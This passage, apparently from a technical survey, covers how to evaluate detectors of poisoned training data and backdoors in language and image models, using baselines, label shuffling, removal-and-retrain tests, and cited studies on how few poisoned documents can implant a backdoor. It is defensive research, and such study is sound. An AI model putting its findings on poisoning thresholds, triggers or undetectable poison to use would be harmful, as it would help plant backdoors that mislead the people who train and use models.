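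The choice of clean code matters more. If an evaluator added 200 files in which careless programmers had made the jinja2 mistake, and CodeTracer flagged all of them, its precision in the SIMPLE test would fall from 33% to about 8%, while its recall would stay the same.

Another test by Gao and colleagues partly addresses this. They mixed poison from four attacks, only one of which had caused the reported output, and report that CodeTracer consistently identified the right one. The attacks disguise the unsafe code in different ways, so CodeTracer may respond to the disguise as well as the flaw. But all the distracting files in this test were also planted, so the result doesn't extend to carelessly written code.

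### A benchmark that the judge has already read

A language model that judges documents may have seen the benchmark during its training. For example, a research paper prints the three-word Latin trigger that switches Gaperon to French, so a model trained on that paper could flag any document that contains those words. It would find all of the poison for that trigger, but its score would not measure how well it detects unpublished triggers.

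Evaluators can check whether the judge has already seen the benchmark's triggers by asking it to describe them without showing it any documents. A correct answer proves that it has, but a wrong answer is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because a model may recognise a phrase that it can't recall.

A better check is to rebuild the benchmark with the same code but a new trigger and new documents, then compare the judge's recall on the two versions. If recall is 95% on the public version and 70% on the new one, the judge's memory of the public version may explain the gap. The two versions must otherwise be alike. Comparing an old benchmark with a different new one would repeat the mistake in WikiMIA, where age was confounded with everything else that had changed.

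### Tests for label sharing

The detector's settings should stay fixed throughout these tests. Those that need only the existing corpus come first.

#### Blind baselines

A blind baseline is a trivial detector that ignores the mechanism under test. An evaluator can build several in an afternoon:

1. Rank the documents by length, by perplexity, and by date or source if the corpus records them.
2. Train a classifier on word counts with 80% of the documents, test it on the other 20%, and repeat until every document has been in a test set. Keep all documents from one template on the same side of the split.
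3. Look for telltale phrases. Choose the phrase with the highest ratio between its frequency in poisoned and in clean documents, add the next best, and continue until the allowed false-positive rate is used up. Then test these phrases on documents that played no part in the choice.
4. If the detector reads a model's activations or gradients, run it again on a model that never trained on the poison.
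5. Compare all of these scores with the detector's score at the same K.

Das and colleagues used the word counts and the phrase search. The phrase search can find a few very distinctive documents even when the two groups look alike on average. In LAION-MI, for example, some members' captions contain non-breaking spaces, a character that the translation program could not produce.

*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the model swap in step 4, for models that make predictions from tables. The auditing method runs on a replacement model trained on entirely different data, and only accuracy above what it reaches there counts as a sign of membership. If a gradient-based poison detector has a P@100 of 60% on the poisoned model and 55% on an unpoisoned one, only 5 percentage points can be due to what the model learned from the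 poison.

A baseline that scores close to the detector, or above it, suggests a problem. If the baselines fail, the evaluator can be more confident but not certain, because another baseline might have succeeded. In the tests that *FiMMIA* describes, LAION-MI was the only dataset mostly unaffected, yet Das and colleagues had already found telltale characters in its captions.

#### Shuffling labels within a source

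This test measures how much of a detector's score comes from recognising the source of the documents. The evaluator groups the documents by source, for example by website or by the model that wrote them. Within each group, they reassign the "poisoned" labels at random, keeping the number of poisoned documents the same, and compute the score again. The average score over a thousand repetitions is what the detector would achieve if it could recognise the sources but not the poison.

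Suppose a corpus of 10,000 documents contains 200 from one language model, 100 of them poisoned, and 9,800 clean ones from the web. The detector's top 100 contains 96 of the model's documents, 52 of them poisoned, so its P@100 is 52%, compared with 1% by chance. Shuffling the labels among the model's 200 documents gives an average P@100 of 48%, because on average half of the 96 would be labeled poisoned, and 95% of the shuffles give between about 41% and 55%. The real score is inside that range, which suggests that the detector may be recognizing the model's documents rather than the poison.

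If a source contains only poisoned documents, shuffling the labels within it changes nothing. The test then can't distinguish detecting the poison from detecting its source, so the evaluator has to add clean documents from that source first. If the detector learned from labelled examples, the evaluator should also shuffle those labels and retrain the detector.

#### Matched clean documents

Adding matched clean documents, with their harmless insertions, can change a score drastically, as in this constructed example.

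A corpus of 10,000 documents contains 100 poisoned ones. The detector ranks ten garbled web pages at the top, followed by 90 of the poisoned documents, so its P@100 is 0.90. The evaluator then replaces 500 of the ordinary clean documents with matched ones and runs the detector again.

| | Ordinary clean documents only | With 500 matched documents |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled pages in the top 100 | 10 | 10 |
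| Matched documents in the top 100 | none in the corpus | 75 |
| Poisoned documents in the top 100 | 90 | 15 |
| P@100 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Enrichment | 90 | 15 |

The garbled pages still fill the top 10 places, and the other 90 now go to documents from the 600 with an insertion. One in six of those 600 is poisoned, so a detector that can't distinguish harmful insertions from harmless ones will put about 15 poisoned documents in its top 100. The detector put about 15 there, within the range of 9 to 21 that chance alone could have produced.

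The enrichment of 15 comes only from finding insertions, so it could be misleading. Among documents with an insertion, the detector does no better than chance.

If the detector had responded to the trigger or the payload, its P@100 would have stayed close to 0.90. A result in between, such as 0.50, would mean the detector has some real ability but the original test exaggerated it. A detector that uses a model trained on the corpus needs a new model, trained on the corpus with the matched documents added.

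#### Rewording the poison

The evaluator paraphrases each poisoned document, keeping the trigger and the payload, and then measures recall again. The backdoor must still work after the paraphrasing, or recall could drop because the new documents have less effect on the model. *DataDignity* (Li et al.) also uses paraphrases to make word matching less useful as a shortcut.

A large drop in recall while the attack still succeeds suggests that the detector relied on the original wording. To interpret the drop, the evaluator can also run the blind baselines on the reworded poison. If recall falls from 95% to 40% for the detector and from 93% to 38% for the word-count classifier, both were probably using the same words.

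#### Swapping the generator

The evaluator has a different model, or a person, write poison for the same attack. Each writer should also produce harmless documents on the same topics. These constructed results are for a detector developed on poison from model A:

| | Written by model A | Written by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents flagged | 96% | 52% |
| Clean documents flagged | 41% | 3% |

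The detector flags 41% of model A's harmless documents, so it partly detects model A's prose. If it responded only to the poison, the columns would be roughly equal. It does detect the poison to some extent, because it flags far more of model B's poisoned documents than of model B's clean ones. An evaluator who measured only recall on model B's poison would have seen recall fall to 52% without knowing why.

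#### Sealed labels

The most demanding test is to have a separate team plant the poison. This team should keep the labels secret and also choose the trigger, the payload and the generator, because a developer who knows how the poison was made can build a detector for that method without seeing a label. Before the test, the team can publish a cryptographic hash of the label list, a short code that lets others detect any later change to the labels without revealing them.

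A much lower score on the sealed attack than on the developers' own test set suggests a problem with the detector, but the sealed attack may also just be harder. To check, the team can plant a second set of poisoned documents that repeats the developers' attack with a new trigger and a new generator. If the detector also does badly on that set, the difficulty of the sealed attack can't be the whole explanation.

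Sealed labels don't protect against every kind of sharing. If the separate team writes all its poisoned documents with one model and takes its clean documents from the web, the detector can still tell them apart by source, so the blind baselines are still needed.

### What an investigator may know

A detector can legitimately share some information with the labels. Someone tracing a real incident has the bad output, and usually the prompt, before anyone knows which documents are poisoned. CodeTracer receives this information and the training files, but not the attacker's method or the number of poisoned files. Withholding the bad output would make the test harder than tracing a real incident.

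A detector may use any information its intended user would have at that point in the work, but not information that exists only because somebody planted the poison and kept a record of it.

| Information | Tracing an incident | Screening a corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Reported prompt and output | Allowed | Not available |
| Which part of the prompt is the trigger | Only if the method works it out | Not available |
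| Examples of the poison | Only those already found in the investigation | Only those found by reading part of the corpus |
| Generator or template of the poison | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Number of poisoned documents | Not allowed | Not allowed |

By this rule, Mack and colleagues were right to put "deploy" in their queries, because a real report of the bad behaviour would contain the trigger. But the way they trained the autoencoders breaks the rule. In every batch, 12.5% of the examples were poisoned, compared with 0.78% of the retrieval corpus, and a defender could not have built such batches without already knowing where some of the poison was.

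The detector should also receive the information in the form a user would have. Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on reports in which GPT-4 had added irrelevant code, and on others that mixed safe and unsafe code, and say that it still worked. This supports their claim that CodeTracer can start from an ordinary user's report. They assume that users report honestly, and acknowledge that an attacker could mislead CodeTracer with a fabricated report.

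A blind baseline should receive the same legitimate information as the detector. For CodeTracer, that baseline is a text search that starts from the reported prompt and output. CodeTracer takes about 47 seconds and costs about $0.33 per reported output, while a text search costs almost nothing. If the search found as many of the poisoned files with as few false alarms, an investigator would have no reason to use CodeTracer on those attacks.

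Some methods, like the one from Pan and colleagues, start from a few known poisoned documents. The evaluator usually takes these seeds from the known poison set, and should leave them out of the score. Suppose 10 of 100 planted documents serve as seeds, and the detector returns all 10 along with 45 of the others. Counting the seeds gives a recall of 55%. Leaving them out gives 50%, because the detector found 45 of the 90 documents it had not been given. The evaluator should also leave out near-copies of the seeds, because a string search would find them.

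## Checking the labels by removing documents and retraining

A document can be called "poisoned" because an attacker planted it or because it taught the model the bad behaviour. The evaluator's record of planted documents provides labels of origin. To get labels of effect, the evaluator can delete documents, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears.

Most planted documents in a successful attack probably meet both definitions, but some meet only one. When Souly and colleagues planted only 100 documents in pretraining data, the backdoor did not work, so those documents were poisoned by origin but had no measurable effect. A careless programmer's file that switches off certificate checks is clean by origin, but a model can learn to do the same from it.

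A detector that finds the documents causing a behaviour scores lower if the labels instead record which documents were planted. Suppose an attacker plants 100 documents, but a formatting script strips the trigger from 40 of them, so only 60 cause the behaviour. Another 20 documents that nobody planted also cause it. One detector flags exactly the 80 documents that cause the behaviour, and another flags exactly the 100 planted ones.

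| | Precision and recall by origin | Precision and recall by effect |
|---|---|---|
| Detector of causes | 75% and 60% | 100% and 100% |
| Detector of planted files | 100% and 100% | 60% and 75% |

Each detector scores perfectly against one set of labels and only moderately well against the other. A developer who wants a safe model needs the first detector, and someone investigating the attacker needs the second.

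Labels of effect are harder to assign because they depend on the rest of the corpus. If 250 planted documents create a backdoor, deleting any one of them leaves 249, which would almost certainly still create it. Testing documents one at a time would therefore show no single document to be responsible, even though the whole set is. An evaluator has to measure the effect of sets of documents instead.

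The four-attack test by Gao and colleagues should be scored with labels of effect, because only one attack caused the reported output. CodeTracer missed 1% to 2% of that attack's files, and its false-positive rate is printed as 0.00. If each attack planted the default 20 files, a detector that also flagged all 60 files from the other attacks would have a false-positive rate of 0.07% (0.0007), which also rounds to 0.00, but its precision would be at most 25%. The printed rates therefore only weakly support the claim that CodeTracer picked out the right attack.

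### Backdoors and natural features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these images was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The hat worked as a trigger, even though a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph and its label was correct.

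Their other example needs no attacker during training. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", because of the training images that happen to be in that class. Earlier researchers had found that adding antlers does the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10. Someone could exploit these features exactly as they would a planted backdoor.

Suppose two corpora contain identical text, but an attacker planted 250 of the documents in one, while 250 unconnected people wrote the same documents in the other. The correct labels of origin differ, but a detector that uses only the text must give both corpora the same labels, so it mislabels documents in at least one of them. Distinguishing the two cases requires information from outside the text.

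Besides the separable activations that clustering needs, Khaddaj and colleagues list three assumptions behind existing defences and how each can fail:

- Some defences assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, and a hat breaks that rule.
- Others assume that poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones, which is false for some attacks that keep the correct labels.
- Defences with a mathematical guarantee assume that every important natural feature occurs in more examples than the attacker can plant, but many useful features are rare.

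They propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Take all the examples with some feature, and let g(k) be how strongly a model favours their given labels, on average, when its training set contains k examples with that feature. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful backdoor has a low g(0), because a model trained without the poison doesn't respond to the trigger, and a high g(M), where M is the number of planted examples. The strength must therefore be large somewhere between 0 and M. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to remove the planted one first.

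This definition is based on effect, so a detector built on it looks for the examples behind the most powerful feature, regardless of who put them there. Any natural examples it flags are false positives under labels based on origin, but they may be as useful to an attacker as planted ones. An evaluator can keep origin as the main standard and still retrain without the flagged documents to check whether they affect the model.

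### Running the removal test

The removal test measures whether a detector's output is good enough to get rid of a backdoor:

1. Train a model on the whole corpus. Measure the ASR, how often the payload appears without the trigger, and performance on ordinary tasks.
2. Delete the detector's top K documents, using the cutoff chosen on the development data.
3. Train a new model on the rest, from the same starting point and with the same settings.
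4. Repeat the measurements from the first step.
5. Do the same after deleting K random documents, and again after deleting exactly the known poison set.
6. Repeat every condition with several random seeds, which change the order of the data and, when training from scratch, the model's initial parameters.

These constructed results are for a corpus of 100,000 documents with 250 planted ones and K = 500.

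| Deleted | Planted documents left | ASR with three seeds | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 250 | 85%, 88%, 91% | 61% |
| 500 random documents | about 249 | 86%, 87%, 90% | 61% |
| The detector's top 500 | 20 | 2%, 4%, 6% | 60% |
| The known poison set | 0 | 0%, 1%, 1% | 61% |

Removing the documents the detector flagged and retraining eliminated nearly all of the backdoor's effect, though slightly less than removing exactly the poisoned documents would have. Deleting random documents left the effect unchanged, so neither the smaller corpus nor the second training run explains the drop. Without the random-deletion comparison, a detector that flagged most of the corpus could pass the test simply because removing so many documents damaged the model.

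Deleting the known poison set and retraining also tests the labels. If the ASR stays high afterwards, the record of poisoned documents may be incomplete, natural documents may teach the same behaviour, or the model may have had the backdoor before this training began. If deleting the detector's list lowers the ASR further than deleting the known set does, some of the documents counted as false positives probably contribute to the behaviour. The evaluator can check this by deleting those documents along with the known set.

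The random documents should resemble the flagged ones in topic and length. Deleting 500 files of web code may make the model worse at writing all web code, including insecure code, and that alone would lower the ASR.

#### A removal test on images

Khaddaj and colleagues tested removal on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. They usually deleted the 10% of images their detector scored highest, trained a new model, and measured its accuracy on ordinary images and on the same images with the trigger added. In this version of the test, a successful removal raises accuracy on the triggered images.

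In the first test, 1.5% of the images were poisoned. Deleting images and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images from 20% to 85%, the same as on ordinary images, while spectral signatures reached only 31%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. At least 85% of the deleted images must have been clean.

Across the eight tests, accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The paper reports no test in which images were deleted at random, so it is unclear how much of this loss comes from having fewer images. A rival method lost less than one point in every test. On triggered images, it did slightly better than the new detector in six tests, but in another it reached only 71%, compared with the new detector's 85%.

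Deleting the examples a detector ranks highest can work well even when its detection score is low. In the third test, the detector's area under the ROC curve was only 0.744, about the same as for a ranking with half of the poison at the top and the rest scattered at random. Yet deleting the top 10% raised accuracy on triggered images from 50% to 84%, almost the level for ordinary images. The deletion may have missed much of the poison and still removed enough to disable the backdoor.

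### Removing what CodeTracer and its rivals flagged

Gao and colleagues also measured the ASR before and after deleting the files that each method flagged. Across the 24 combinations of flaw and attack, it ranged from 17% to 89% before removal and was at most 3% after they removed the files that CodeTracer flagged. CodeTracer had found nearly all the planted files, so we would expect this drop if those files caused the behaviour.

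The results for the rival methods are more informative about how recall relates to the ASR. Poison Forensics (PoiF) is a clustering method, and RAGForensics is the tracing method that Zhang and colleagues developed for RAG databases. CB-GPT, CB-CGPT, BadCode and CodePoi are attacks, like SIMPLE.

| Flaw and attack | Method | Recall | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jinja2, CB-GPT | CodeTracer | 99% | 65% | 1% |
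| jinja2, CB-GPT | PoiF | 83% | 65% | 20% |
| jinja2, CB-CGPT | RAGForensics | 76% | 57% | 17% |
| jinja2, CB-CGPT | PoiF | 58% | 57% | 43% |
| jinja2, BadCode | PoiF | 41% | 50% | 50% |
| socket, SIMPLE | AttnTrace | 16% | 85% | 93% |
| jinja2, CodePoi | All-at-Once | 11% | 62% | 33% |

High recall generally goes with a large drop in ASR. In ten of the results, a rival method found more than half of the poison, and the ASR fell each time, but only to between 9% and 54%. Even a few missed files can evidently matter in fine-tuning. PoiF's recall on CB-GPT was 83%, which left an average of three to four of the 20 planted files among about 80,000 others, and the attack still succeeded on a fifth of the prompts.

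The last two rows of the table look strange, because the ASR rose after one removal and halved after another that took out only about two planted files. Gao and colleagues report no random deletion, but All-at-Once comes close to one, since it never found more than 14% of the poison and flagged at most 29 clean files. In 23 of the 24 combinations, the ASR changed by between −4 and +7 points after its removals. Changes of that size are probably noise from retraining or measurement, and AttnTrace's 8-point rise is barely larger.

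The exception is CodePoi in the jinja2 case. All ten rivals lowered the ASR there from 62% to between 33% and 43%, although their recall ranged from 11% to 40%. PoiF had the highest recall of the ten, yet it left the highest ASR. Something other than removing poison probably explains much of this drop. For instance, the original model may have learned the backdoor unusually well, or the 62% may be a mistake. Training several models after random deletions would help settle this.

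Gao and colleagues did not test deleting exactly the planted files, so it is unknown whether the clean files that CodeTracer flagged contributed to the ASR. If that deletion had lowered the ASR just as far, the flagged clean files would have made no difference, even if many contain the same flaw. The paper also gives no figures for how well the retrained models complete ordinary code.

### How many missed documents are too many

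Whether missed documents can still create a backdoor seems to depend more on their number than on their share of the corpus. The best evidence is a study by Souly and colleagues, which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

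The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output across 300 prompts. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at all four model sizes, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so their share of the training data hardly mattered.

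Further experiments by Souly and colleagues on other behaviours support this. They taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German, and they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples predicted the attack's success much better than their share of the data did.

For a detector, the number of planted documents left is M × (1 − recall). A recall of 90% sounds good, but if the attacker planted 2,500 documents, 250 remain, which was enough in this study. To leave no more than T documents, a detector needs a recall of at least 1 − T/M:

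| Planted documents | Recall that leaves 250 | Recall that leaves 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 60% |
| 500 | 50% | 80% |
| 2,500 | 90% | 96% |
| 25,000 | 99% | 99.6% |

If an evaluator plants 250 documents and finds 90% of them, only 25 remain and the backdoor will probably fail. In a corpus with 2,500 poisoned documents, the same recall would leave 250 and would not protect the developer. A developer needs to estimate how many documents an attacker could plant to judge whether a given recall is enough.

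The figure of 250 applies to a simple backdoor that produces gibberish. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern will hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to implant. No numbers between 100 and 250 were tested, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. In CodeTracer's fine-tuning tests, by contrast, 20 files were usually enough. The calculation also assumes that the missed documents are as effective as the others, but a detector based on influence might miss mainly the weak ones.

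In October 2026, Hu and colleagues reported on a more complex behaviour. Even at the lowest poisoning rate they tested, far below the rate in their main experiments, the trigger had a weak effect, and the behaviour never appeared without the trigger. The size of the effect is uncertain because they trained only one model at each of the low rates and the effect did not shrink steadily as the rate fell. They conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall.

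How they counted successes also matters for a removal test. They gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if the payload appeared at least once, since an attacker may get many chances. A model that misbehaves in 0.1% of attempts will do so at least once in 32 attempts on about 3% of prompts. A removal test with 100 prompts and one attempt at each would probably miss the misbehavior.

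### When retraining is expensive or inconclusive

The four conditions of a removal test, with three seeds each, require 12 training runs. This is practical when fine-tuning a small model, but few evaluators could pretrain a large one 12 times. In their German experiment, Souly and colleagues saved compute by starting from a public checkpoint halfway through the model's original training and continuing for a few hundred steps. An evaluator can do the same if the checkpoint was saved before the model trained on any of the poison.

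Continuing to train the poisoned model on the cleaned corpus takes even less compute, but the result is hard to interpret. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their backdoor, so the ASR could fall even if the detector had found no poisoned documents. A comparison model given the same extra training after documents are deleted at random would show how much of the fall comes from the extra training.

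Retraining smaller models also saves compute. The gibberish backdoor needed about the same number of poisoned documents at every model size, so a small model might be adequate for checking labels for that attack. For the behaviour that Hu and colleagues studied, however, the ASR increased with model size in every configuration. Removing enough documents to disable the backdoor in a small model could therefore leave enough poison to affect a larger one.

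Unlearning changes a trained model to undo the influence of chosen documents. Thota and Nilizadeh report that it was four to six times more efficient than full retraining for their summarisation models. But if the behaviour persists after unlearning the documents a detector flagged, the detector may have missed the poison or the unlearning may not have worked. Applying the same procedure to the known poison set would show which.

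#### Redundant poison

A removal test can make a useful detector look worthless when the corpus contains more poisoned documents than are needed to create the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that 250 and 500 documents each produced a strong backdoor. If a detector found half of the 500, 250 would remain, and the retrained model would probably behave much like the original.

Khaddaj and colleagues had this problem with an attack that poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10. To estimate the strength of the feature, they trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the images. Every half contained so many poisoned images that a few more or fewer made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. The area under the ROC curve for separating poisoned from clean images by this measure was 0.61, compared with at least 0.97 in their other seven tests. When they trained on 30% of the images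 instead, the area rose to 0.99.

An evaluator can account for redundancy by training extra models with, say, 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% of the known poison set deleted at random, and measuring how the ASR changes. Suppose the ASR stays at 90% until fewer than 50 poisoned documents remain, then drops sharply. A detector that reduces 500 poisoned documents to 100 has removed most of the documents that must go before the ASR falls, even though retraining after its removals shows no improvement. Recall measures this progress, while the ASR measures how safe the resulting model is.

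#### Unknown triggers

All of these measurements require a trigger. A developer who screens a real corpus doesn't have one, so they can't compare ASR before and after deletion. Standard benchmarks are not a substitute, because the poisoned models from Hu and colleagues did about as well on them as unpoisoned ones. If a developer deletes the flagged documents, retrains and sees no change on these benchmarks, the corpus may have been clean, the deletion may have removed a backdoor, or a backdoor may still be there.

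Someone tracing an incident is in a better position, because the reported prompt presumably contains the trigger. They can run that prompt many times on the original and retrained models, along with variations that keep different parts of it. If the retrained model no longer produces the bad output, the deleted documents probably contributed to it, as long as deleting random documents doesn't also stop it. The retrained model could still respond to a second trigger that nobody has reported.
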